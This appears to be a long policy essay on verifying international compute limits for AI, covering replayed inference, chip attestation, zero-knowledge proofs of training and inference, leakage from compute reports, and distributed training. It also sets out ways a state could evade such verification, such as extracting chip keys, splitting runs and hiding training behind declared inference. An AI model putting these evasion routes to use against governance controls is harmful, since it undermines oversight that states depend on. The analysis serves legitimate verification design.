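### Why inference is easier to reproduce than training

Anyone with the model and its software needs very little else to reproduce an answer. A 100,000-token conversation with Llama 3.1 405B takes up less than a megabyte, and re-running it requires about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training the model took nearly 400 million times as much computation and more than 100 million times as many tokens.

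The sealed room could use this gap to test records without anyone reading the operator's code. The operator would first commit to an approved model and its software. The room would then accept a record only if it could reproduce the output from that model using, say, at most one megabyte of extra data and 10¹⁸ FLOP. Ordinary conversations would pass easily, but a full training run would need tens of millions of times more computation than the limit allows.

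An operator could try to cheat by dividing training into steps small enough to pass. But each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and these are not part of the approved model. The operator would have to declare them as extra data, and for Llama 3.1 they come to 810 gigabytes, about 800,000 times the limit. This margin could shrink, because video would need a higher data limit than text and researchers keep finding ways to compress the updates that training requires.

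Checking declared training requires much more computation or storage. If the sealed room had 100 H100s, it could re-run 3,000 of these conversations in about two hours at 40% utilisation, or in less than two days at 2%. If an operator divided the training of Llama 3.1 into 1,000 equal segments, re-running just one would take the same chips 11 days at 40% utilisation. With 100,000 segments, each would take less than three hours, but the operator would have to store 81 petabytes of weights.

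The taps would also cost more for training than for inference. The chips in an inference system can work in groups of a few hundred, and little except text and files passes in or out of each group, so that is all a tap there has to handle. A training run may need one perimeter around a whole cluster, or taps on the much faster cables inside it. For reasons like these, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends starting with a demonstration on existing chips that covers only inference.

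### Where the re-running would take place

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme with a different kind of sealed room. Each data centre would contain simple hardware built only for verification, and a separate data centre that both states had checked would run the confidential computations. The report concludes that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. It bases this on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread large training runs over many small sites and that the agreement must cover secret military uses of AI.

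Cankaya would prefer a room inside each monitored data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. But each additional room is another place where secrets could leak. A shared centre would be easier to guard, but states would have to send it their most valuable files and agree that its hardware was safe, as they would with Shavit's trusted cluster. A government whose main fear is losing its weights would probably find the local room easier to accept.

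Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would apply taps and re-running to almost all the AI chips in the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would move their chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each could send auditors. A small group of servers at each site would re-run samples of the recorded traffic to confirm that it came from approved models running approved code.

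The $10 billion ceiling that Rodriguez and Cox report for the first hardware is about $500 for each frontier chip in Epoch AI's count. The further 0.1–1% added to the cost of new data centres would also meet Cankaya's target of keeping the cost of verification below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the cost of the hardware it monitors. These costs are forecasts for unfinished equipment, which Astral Codex Ten expects to take another one to two years. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists converting existing data centres to inference-only use among its priorities and describes that work as partly under way.

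## Attestation by chips and zero-knowledge proofs

Re-running samples of recorded work requires a sealed room in the inspected state's data centre, with computers from both states inside it. Two other kinds of evidence might replace part of this process. A chip can sign a statement about what it ran, but the statement is only as reliable as the chip's defences. Alternatively, the operator can produce a mathematical proof that anyone can check on an ordinary computer, though producing it takes a great deal of extra computation.

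### What a chip can sign

Attestation starts at the factory, where the manufacturer puts a secret number, called a private key, into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the chip can sign with the private key, but anyone who has the certificate can check the signature.

1. As the chip starts up, it hashes its firmware (its built-in control software) and the program it loads.
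2. The verifying party sends it a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hashes together with that number.
4. The verifying party checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with those of approved software.

To verify a limit on compute, the approved software could count the FLOP each chip performs. Each chip would sign its running total, and the verifying state would add up the totals from all the chips.

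Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption. A model's owner sends the encrypted weights to the machine and releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area, so the people who run the machine cannot read them. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support this, and Harack considers it good enough for commercial models. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 verification researchers and engineers, notes that current versions are typically impractical for large-scale training or for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

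### When a rival state owns the chip

Companies designed confidential computing for customers such as a bank that rents chips from a cloud provider. The bank worries about a dishonest employee or another customer. The bank and the provider both trust the chipmaker, and the provider would lose business if anyone caught it tampering.

Under an agreement between rivals, the inspected state would own the chips and keep them for years in a building it controls. Its laboratories could open a chip and try to read the private key. If they succeeded, the state could sign any statement with that key, including a false FLOP total.

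A stolen key covers only one chip, so a state hiding a run on 10,000 chips this way would have to extract 10,000 keys. It would do better to find a flaw shared by every chip of the same model. It could also steal the manufacturer's certificate-signing key and certify chips that do not exist.

According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, confidential computing typically gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so the chips would also need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. The report also says that attestations from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state are unlikely to be enough on their own. Measurements from outside, such as power readings, are harder to falsify in some ways.

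The manufacturer is a second problem. If the inspected state's own companies make the chips, its government could order them to hand over the keys or build in a mode that stops the counter, so the United States would have reason to doubt an attestation signed by a Huawei chip. If the other side's companies make them, the inspected state has to worry that the chips will leak its secrets, as China would with Nvidia's chips. Laboratory inspection cannot fully settle either doubt, because sabotage in the silicon can be almost undetectable.

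AI has made software flaws easier to find. In early 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from the public after reporting that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though nobody was defending the network.

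These results concern software and networks, so they don't show that an AI system could read a key out of a chip's hardware. But attestation depends on firmware, and one firmware flaw can affect every chip of a given model. A state could look for such flaws in chips it already owns, with no time limit and no risk of detection. Manufacturers may be unable to fix flaws in code built permanently into a chip.

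The same abilities help defenders. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, told the workshop that cheaper formal verification could remove many vulnerabilities. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers specified, and it is easiest for small programs. A power meter with a few thousand lines of code is therefore a better candidate for a trusted device than a modern AI chip with all its software.

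### A separate processor to enforce the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal to build such a device into AI hardware. In the version by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, a small "guarantee processor" would monitor what the AI chip does and check it against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both would resist tampering. Anyone could examine the design, and states could update the rules without replacing the hardware, so a limit on training could change as the technology did.

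FlexHEG would reduce the amount of hardware that both states have to trust, but not to zero, because a published blueprint does not prove that a factory followed it. The states would also need to ensure that neither could change the rules alone, since whoever controlled the updates could switch off the other's chips or gain access to their contents.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimated that chips built for verification would take six to ten years to go from specification to use across whole data centres. They add that an open design such as FlexHEG would make states less dependent on a few manufacturers but would take even longer, because governments would have to agree on the hardware. Chips already in use would need another method of verification in the meantime.

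### A small zero-knowledge proof

With a mathematical proof, the two states would not have to trust each other's chips. The physicists who compared warheads borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, and its original form suits a compute limit well.

Suppose the limit is 10 units of 10²⁴ FLOP each, and a state's training run used 7. The state wants to prove that it stayed within the limit without revealing the 7. It uses a kind of commitment that can be added without revealing the hidden values, so combining a commitment to 7 with a commitment to 3 gives a valid commitment to 10. Each commitment contains a random number, so nobody can find the hidden value by trying every possibility.

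The run is 3 units below the limit, and 3 is 0011 in binary. The state commits to its total, T, and to each of the four binary digits. It then has to show two things. The first is that:

T + 8a + 4b + 2c + d = 10

Here a, b, c and d are the digits. The state combines the sealed commitments in these proportions and opens only the result, which is 10 and reveals nothing about the parts.

It also has to show that each digit is 0 or 1. For each digit, it makes two new commitments, one to 0 and one to 1, in a secret order. The verifying state then tosses a coin.

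- **Heads:** the state opens both new commitments, showing that they contain a 0 and a 1.
- **Tails:** the state points to the new commitment that matches the digit and proves that the difference between the two is zero, without opening either.

Heads reveals nothing about the digit, and tails reveals only a match with one of two commitments in an unknown order.

If the run had used 12 units, the digits would have to add up to −2, which is impossible with zeros and ones. The state would have to use a false digit, such as −2, and could prepare for heads or for tails but not for both. Its chance of escaping detection would be at most 1/2 in one round and about one in a trillion over 40 rounds.

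Practical systems replace the coin tosses with the output of a hash function, which the prover cannot control. The proof is then a file that the verifying state can check later without exchanging messages with the prover.

This proof shows only that the committed number is no more than 10. A state could commit to 7 after a run that used 70. Checking that the number matches what the chips did is much harder.

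### Proving the size of a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their scheme to make that connection. It relies on Merkle roots, which are commitments to large tables of data. A program hashes every entry in the table, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. To reveal one entry in a table of a billion, the owner supplies only that entry and about 30 hashes that link it to the root.

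1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights, a precise description of one training step and a list of promises, including a maximum number of FLOP.
2. An auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the description.
3. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every step. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
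4. The auditor picks a step and some entries in its results. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and feeds the numbers into a public checking program, which compares them with the commitments and checks the arithmetic.
5. The auditor receives a proof that the program accepted the numbers, but not the numbers themselves.

Each proof also carries a counter:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ L

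F(t) is the total FLOP after step t, and f(t) is the FLOP that the committed description implies for that step. L is the promised maximum. A run that exceeded L could not produce a valid proof for its next step.

The checking program examines only a sample of the multiplications. The auditor picks 4,605 entries from each large table, which is almost certain to catch an error if 1% of the entries are false, but the chance falls to about 37% if only one entry in 10,000 is false.

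The weights, the data and the description of the model stay secret. The auditor learns the number of layers, roughly how large the model is and the promised maximum. The counter is also public in this design, so a rival could follow the pace of the run. A proof like the one in the small example could hide the counter and show only that it was below the limit.

The taps are essential because, without an independent check, a developer could fabricate a consistent record of a small training run and use it to explain what its chips were doing during a forbidden one. So although the scheme replaces the verifying state's computers in the sealed room, it still needs that state's equipment on the cables. A cheaper version would use network cards that attest to their own software, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this version too weak against well-resourced adversaries.

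### What the team measured and what it projected

Earlier estimates suggested that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their method to add 2–10% to the developer's costs, mainly because the proof checks results the chips have already calculated instead of repeating the calculation. They estimate that making and checking the proofs would cost another fraction of a percent of the training budget.

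| Part of the scheme | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making training give identical results when repeated | Added 1.6–8.2% on a model with 7 billion weights, using eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | A test version added 1.6–3.3%; projected to fall to 0.5–1.5% |
| Proof of a complete training step | Not built |
| Matching the traffic on the cables to the committed results | Unsolved |
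| Training across several data centres | Not yet covered |
| Models that activate only some of their weights for each token | Not yet covered |
| Reinforcement learning | Not yet covered |

The proof of a training step is the biggest risk. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the weight-update calculation for a full language model in the number formats that chips use. The team's first target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The team acknowledges that it would have to redesign the protocol if that failed.

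Even if the method works, full proofs will be slow. At the speed the team assumes, proving one step of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 chips about seven hours. Proving 300 steps, enough for a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of them, would take those chips about 88 days. The low projected cost therefore depends on mixing full proofs with much smaller checks.

Chips also occasionally make errors without warning. The team expects between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size, so auditors would again have to distinguish hardware faults from cheating.

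The measurements support the claim that developers could keep the necessary records with little overhead, at least when training divides the model in the simplest way. Another common method, which splits individual calculations among chips in the same server, currently loses 64–89% of its communication speed when made to give repeatable results. The claim that a state could turn such records into a proof is still a projection. The team estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, which would put it in mid-2029. The scheme does not cover models that activate only some of their weights, or training by reinforcement learning. Many leading models already use the first and depend heavily on the second, so by then these cases may matter more than the one the scheme covers.

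### Anthropic's proof of inference

Proofs of inference are much further along. In 2024 one system took about an hour to prove an answer from a model with 81 million weights, and another took under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the work partly as a contribution to verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

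*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which the provider first commits to the model's weights. This takes about 39 minutes on one H100, and the commitment can be used for roughly 16 million requests. After the model answers a request, the provider repeats the calculation on separate hardware and produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that answer. An ordinary processor can check the 19-megabyte proof in about 17 seconds without the weights.

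FlashProve saves work because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. The system proves the calculations that took place and that the model selected the right weights for them. It hides which weights the model selected, but not the model's general design.

Anthropic says proving a model's computation takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Proving 24 requests took 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needed to read the same requests on eight H100s. The ratio rose to 94 when that software ran at its heaviest tested load, which used its chips more efficiently. Both figures come from the technical report, as described in a detailed Chinese account, 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*.

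These ratios depend on the choice of baseline. A chip reads a prompt quickly because it processes many tokens at once, but it generates a reply one token at a time. The main test checked only the first token after the prompt, but checking every token of a reply took no measurably longer. The ratio would therefore probably be lower if the baseline were the full time needed to produce a long reply. The comparison also used two different versions of the model. FlashProve ran one with 4-bit weights that the team had converted to whole-number arithmetic, and the ordinary software ran an 8-bit floating-point version.

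The comparison with earlier work needs even more caution, because the earlier system ran on a single small desktop computer and, as 孙 notes, the two tests set different tasks. That system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, so FlashProve appears more than 5,000 times faster. FlashProve's headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in a request. The speed is about 39 tokens per second if only the reply tokens that the proof checks are counted.

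Proving inference costs 72 to 94 times as much as running it, so no company could afford to prove all its inference, but a verifying state would need proofs only for a random sample. FlashProve could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes on one H100. If a company spent 1% as much on proofs as on inference, it could prove roughly one request in every 7,200 to 9,400.

The length limit is a more serious obstacle than the cost. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, while a long conversation or an AI agent's task can run to 100,000 or more. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable, a start-up, announced a system in August with a limit of 16,000 tokens. It describes the start-up's results as early and based on a single H100.

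Rival governments would also need a different version of FlashProve, because a verifying state should see neither the prompt nor the answer. FlashProve's current user already has both and wants to know which model produced the answer. A proof could in principle refer to committed prompts and answers without revealing them, as the training scheme does with data, but FlashProve's published tests do not cover this.

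The software can be inspected completely, unlike a chip. Anthropic published the code and wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Each government could write its own checking program from the specification. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly. The program that produces the zero-knowledge proofs has not been formally verified. An error in it could not make a correct checker accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights, so the inspected state would have the most reason to examine that program.

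### What the proofs assume

FlashProve's security depends on the hash function BLAKE2, according to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026). Someone trying to cheat should be unable to find two different inputs with the same hash, or to steer the hashes that replace the verifier's random choices. The team aimed for 128-bit security, meaning a successful attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The training scheme uses two other hash functions, SHA-256 and Poseidon. Proofs require much less computation with Poseidon, but it is newer and cryptographers have tested it less. The designers say another function could replace it.

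A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that chips commonly use for attestations, but no known quantum attack does comparable damage to a good hash function. The small example above also used a type of commitment that a quantum computer could break.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The result matters for hash functions because anyone can write an attack on one as a 3-SAT puzzle. But the security of BLAKE2 and SHA-256 does not depend on the hypothesis, and a method that is faster in theory may still be far too slow to break them.

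A puzzle that describes a modern hash function has tens of thousands of variables. Suppose a new algorithm could solve a puzzle with n variables in 2 to the power of √n steps, far fewer than exponential time would allow. With 50,000 variables, it would still need about 2²²⁴ steps, many more than the 2¹²⁸ that designers already consider infeasible. The refutation therefore does not break these proofs by itself, though it is a reason to watch for practical attacks and to make hash functions easy to replace. A fast, practical method for all such puzzles could break the proofs, but whether one exists is an open question.

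### Computation that no proof mentions

A perfect proof shows that a particular calculation took place and had certain properties, but it cannot rule out other calculations on another chip, in another building or on the same chip an hour later. A state could prove that the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples completed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, but the proof would not show what the cluster did in the other 71 days of the period.

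As in Shavit's scheme, a state could also report one large run as several, because each part would have its own counter and valid proof. To prevent this, the agreement would need either Shavit's rule about starting weights or a rule that adds the earlier run's total to the new counter.

Proofs of inference leave the same gap. 孙 reports Anthropic's idea that a company limited to inference could submit proofs covering a certain period, but notes that these proofs would not rule out training at the same time. Suppose the 10,000-chip cluster proves that it performed 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of inference in 100 days. At 20% utilisation, that work would have occupied every chip for the whole period. If the operator secretly achieved 40%, the work took only 50 days, leaving enough time to train a model with another 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifying state would need an independent measure of how fast the chips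 could have worked.

*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) treats proofs and re-runs as only part of a verification system, alongside measures to account for undeclared computation. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into proving inference. Proofs of inference would suit an agreement to stop training altogether, but an agreement that allowed training up to a limit would need proofs of training, which are harder.

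On known chips, the verifying state could combine proofs with power meters or with the memory-filling test that Cankaya suggests. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker outlined a related approach in which operators would prove cryptographically that they had erased a machine's memory. All these methods require the verifying state to know where the machine is.

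## What a compute total gives away and what it misses

Suppose the verifying state has found every machine, and sensors, taps and proofs give it an accurate figure for the computation at each site, while the inspected state keeps its weights, code and data secret. A rival that receives these figures every week can still learn things from the pattern that no single figure would reveal. The figures may also be inadequate, because a state can build a more capable AI system without exceeding the limit on computation.

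### What a rival can infer from a series of totals

Suppose the total for the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples is reported every day. For weeks, while researchers try out ideas and many chips are idle, the total is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day. On 1 March it jumps to 3.5 × 10²³ and stays there for 80 days, except for two days when it falls almost to zero. A rival could conclude that a long training run began on 1 March, that the cluster broke down twice, and that a new model would be ready soon after the run ended in late May.

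Daley expects that a series of totals would reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of outages would reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Totals could also expose bottlenecks. If a state installed 5,000 more chips and its total barely rose, a rival might suspect a shortage of power or networking equipment. If totals at several commercial sites doubled within three days of a military crisis, the rival would learn how fast the state could mobilise its chips.

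A rival would combine the totals with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements, scientific publications and shipments of parts. It could also store the totals and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the inspected state has to consider what the rival might infer then as well as now.

Daley thinks these fears could escalate. A state that worries about such inferences will release less data, which makes its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, which makes the state more worried. Daley supports this with reasoning and historical cases rather than measurements of how much a rival would learn. For large sites, some of this information is already public, since outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they cannot easily see when a particular run starts or fails.

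### Filterability

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. It requires that designers separate evidence of compliance from everything else the monitoring equipment picks up, and that the inspected state be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Filterability applies Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control, which concerns what a single instrument collects, to a whole verification regime.

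A technical body would first specify the attackers and list what they could learn from each mechanism beyond whether the state was complying. It would then test how much more they could learn by repeating queries or combining the results with data from other sources. It would also limit how long inspectors could keep records.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure, the practice of releasing no more than a check requires. This work measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He regards it as a demonstration of a method, but considers it still conjecture that a complete regime could achieve filterability against a hostile state. No safeguard inside the regime can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

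*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving inference by commercial AI services, shows what an explicit list of leaks looks like. The designers define the permitted leakage, L, as two sets of information combined:

L = L(API) ∪ L(pub)

L(API) is what customers of such services already receive, including the answer, the token count and the timing. L(pub) is what the provider publishes, including the dates of model updates and a log of outages.

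The designers deliberately leave out a running count of all customers' requests, because a customer could send one request on Monday and another on Tuesday, subtract the first count from the second, and learn how much business the provider had done in between. They permit the outage log so that customers can tell a shortage of working machines from a calculation that the system will not prove. Between rival states, however, an outage log would disclose exactly what Daley worries about, so a list drawn up for customers would not suit a treaty.

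Accurate reports can still leak information in this way. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical study of structured arguments between AI systems, accurate transcripts can together disclose a lot, and breaking off an exchange can also reveal information. The paper suggests remedies such as shorter exchanges and less precise reporting, but each needs its own analysis because it may also make the final verdict less reliable.

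### Delay, rounding, ranges and yes-or-no answers

For compute totals, less precise reporting could take several forms, each of which makes cheating harder to detect.

The inspected state could hold back each figure for 30 days, so that a rival never knew what its chips were currently doing. It could hand over a commitment to each figure the same day, which would stop it from changing the figure later. But the 10,000-chip cluster takes only 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of that size would be over before the first report arrived. Daley notes that discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A larger run leaves more time. Training a model the size of Grok 4 on 145,000 such chips would take 100 days and pass 10²⁶ FLOP on day 20. The verifying state would learn this from the delayed report around day 50, halfway through the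 run.

Rounding hides small changes, but the errors can accumulate. Suppose the cluster reports weekly totals to the nearest 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator who kept each week's true figure just below the rounding point could conceal almost 5 × 10²³ FLOP a week, or nearly 7 × 10²⁴ over 14 weeks. The states could avoid this by rounding the running total instead, since the error would then never exceed 5 × 10²³ FLOP. However, the rival could roughly estimate the pace by subtracting each week's running total from the next.

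A state could also report only a range for its total, such as 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A state near the bottom of that range could almost triple its computation without changing its report. When the total crosses a boundary between ranges, the rival learns almost exactly what the total was on that date.

A yes-or-no answer to whether the total is below an agreed limit reveals the least. It also gives the least warning, because the answer is the same at 1% of the limit as at 99%. A second threshold at half the limit would give some warning but would require the state to reveal one more yes-or-no answer.

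The question must cover all of a state's sites together. If two sites each performed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the state could truthfully report that each was below 10²⁵, even though their combined total was above it. The zero-knowledge method described earlier could solve this problem because it lets a state add up sealed totals and prove that the sum is below a limit without opening any of them.

The states would also have to fix the threshold in advance. If a rival could choose a new one for each question, ten questions would locate the total to within about a thousandth of the original range, because each answer can halve the remaining range. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an auditor inside a secure enclave answers questions about private code. The system caps the number of questions, which limits the leakage to about 80 bits per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers.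 That may be a tight limit for a large body of code, but it is far too loose for a compute total, which ten answers can reveal quite precisely.

The *AViD Workshop 2026* report similarly argues that the coarse measurements from power meters and other simple sensors can be an advantage when states fear leaks. But the A100 experiment by Kimpson and colleagues showed that an energy total alone could leave room for more hidden work than the chip's whole declared capacity.

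### How capability can rise under a fixed limit

Even an exact total is useful only if the amount of computation helps predict what a model can do. Daley separates three problems that people often treat as one. The first is detecting a secret cluster, and the second is adding up the computation in a run that several companies have split. The third is that better algorithms let a state that obeys the limit produce the kind of model the limit was supposed to prevent.

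Suppose that a dangerous capability takes C FLOP to train today, that the limit is L, and that researchers halve the computation required every h years. The limit stops working after this many years:

t = h × log₂(C/L)

If the capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁵, the states begin with a tenfold margin. That margin disappears in about 3.3 years if researchers halve the requirement every year, and in about 20 months if they halve it every six months. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a tenfold margin lasts a few years at most when algorithms improve quickly.

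According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers can now use a fraction of the computation that earlier models needed to produce open-weight models that reason well. The paper calls the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP "structurally obsolete" for defining systemic risk. That judgement concerns only one legal threshold. To decide how often to revise the limit in an agreement, its parties would need to measure how quickly the required computation is falling.

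Puri, cited in the same paper, found that models well below current thresholds can pose significant safety risks, but that simply lowering the thresholds would disrupt many harmless academic and commercial uses. The paper concludes that states would have to keep adjusting compute limits and eventually add tests of what models can do. Inspectors would need some access to the models to run such tests, so states would have to disclose more than the scale of their computation.

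A developer can also improve an existing model without a large new training run. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four ways in which this weakens a threshold:

- **Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller set of data, often for a particular skill.
- **Model reuse** includes distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an older and usually larger one.
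- **Model expansion** turns a trained model into a bigger one, so the developer does not have to start again.
- **More computation at inference** lets a model work for longer on each problem.

The compute recorded for a distilled model depends on the accounting rules. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a smaller one learned from it using 10²⁴, a regulator could record the smaller model's training as 10²⁴ FLOP, or as 1.01 × 10²⁶ if the larger model's training counts too. If both states had kept to the limit from the start, distillation would mainly spread capabilities that the agreement already allowed. It would be more dangerous if a state could distill a model that someone outside the agreement had trained.

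Extra computation at inference is harder to deal with because it involves no training run. Daley points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, can gain new capabilities this way. A limit on a site's total computation would still cover this extra computation, but a limit on training would not.

Better accounting can close some of these gaps. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for an accounting standard that would be harder to game, work consistently across companies and countries, and not discourage developers from making their models safer. But such a standard cannot stop a permitted amount of computation from becoming more useful.

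*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for limits, and four of them specify thresholds. One would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷, so the highest limits are a thousand times the lowest. The strictest proposal, MIRI's draft treaty, also prohibits training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP, which partly closes the fine-tuning gap. Two others cap the speed of a cluster at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The 10,000-chip cluster would just reach the lower cap at full speed.

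MIRI takes the more radical view that states wanting lasting control over AI capabilities would also have to restrict machine learning research, since that research is what improves the algorithms. MIRI's researchers explored more than 20 ways to verify such restrictions, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. Automated systems could carry out many of the reviews and involve people only when necessary. Even so, a state that had agreed to report totals in order to protect its code would give up much of that protection.

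### Runs split between sites

A developer could divide a large training run among several companies' data centres, each of which would report a modest total. Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could probably detect this (*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*). Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that this argument holds only if each provider can tell what kind of work its machines are doing. They built a classifier for this purpose that uses readings already available to software on the hardware. Under a treaty, somebody would also have to compare the providers' results across borders.

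Small undeclared sites are a greater concern. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled a developer who had up to two years to complete a training run spread across sites with ordinary internet connections. Each site had the computing power of at most 16 H100s, the largest size that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

| Threshold passed (FLOP) | Number of small sites | Hardware cost | Computation that would train an equally good model at one site |
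|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column is smaller than the threshold in the larger runs for two reasons. Copies of the model at different sites diverge as they train, so combining them wastes some of the computation. Each site also has little memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than would be efficient. A cheat could therefore evade a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at little cost, but evading one of 10²⁶ would take thousands of sites and billions of dollars. The resulting model would be only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about a fifth as much computation.

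These results come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments, and the techniques are improving. Rahman originally assumed that developers could compress the data passing between sites 16-fold. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model, was then trained with 146-fold compression and negligible loss of quality.

Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining company accounts, protecting whistleblowers and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds that inspecting one site might uncover links to the others. It says an evader is highly unlikely to be able to keep such an operation secret. That seems reasonable for an operation with thousands of sites, which would need many staff and a lot of equipment, but less so for an operation with only two.

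### Whether a large run is still a useful warning

Cankaya thinks compute totals and training-to-inference ratios are insufficient to detect covert work. In Cankaya's analysis, the hardest violation to detect is a state secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as an influence campaign. The amount and kind of computation could both match the state's declaration exactly. A system that records enough to detect such use should also be able to detect unapproved models and covert training.

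Daley asks much less of the regime. In his reference case, both states may continue to develop AI, and each wants only to know in advance when the other begins a very large run. Such a run needs chips, power and coordination, and produces evidence before the model is finished. Daley accepts that training compute will not always be a good proxy for capability, but defends it for now as a practical warning sign that the states would have to replace or supplement as the technology changed.

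Both positions can be right because they concern different agreements. Advance notice of a large run is valuable as long as the most capable new models still require large runs. A state will learn less from the absence of a large run as more progress comes from algorithms and inference.

### Disclosing how the compute is divided

One compromise is to report how much computation goes into each broad activity, including research into better algorithms. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computation among activities such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would verify that the visible computation matches the report and that the company has no hidden computation.

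The proposal is meant to help slow AI development, initially among companies rather than rival states. Lifland argues that most restrictions would need this kind of check, even those that do not mention computation. For instance, if a company promised to wait before using a new model in its own research, auditors would have to confirm that none of its machines was running the model.

Lifland also warns that only delaying training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better algorithms during the delay, and capabilities could jump once training resumed. Because researchers test their ideas by running experiments, limiting research compute could slow algorithmic progress as well as training. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a related policy under which companies would have incentives to move resources from automated AI research to activities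 such as inference and new applications if that research crossed a defined risk threshold.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a company could produce such a report.

1. The company logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. Entries for research also include the code and datasets.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and staff then classify each job according to whether it advances AI capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its hardware was idle.
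3. It publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research, since a company could otherwise relabel much of its work. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the boundary precisely. Their example of a company that is not slowing down looks like this:

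| Use of computation | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that advances capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

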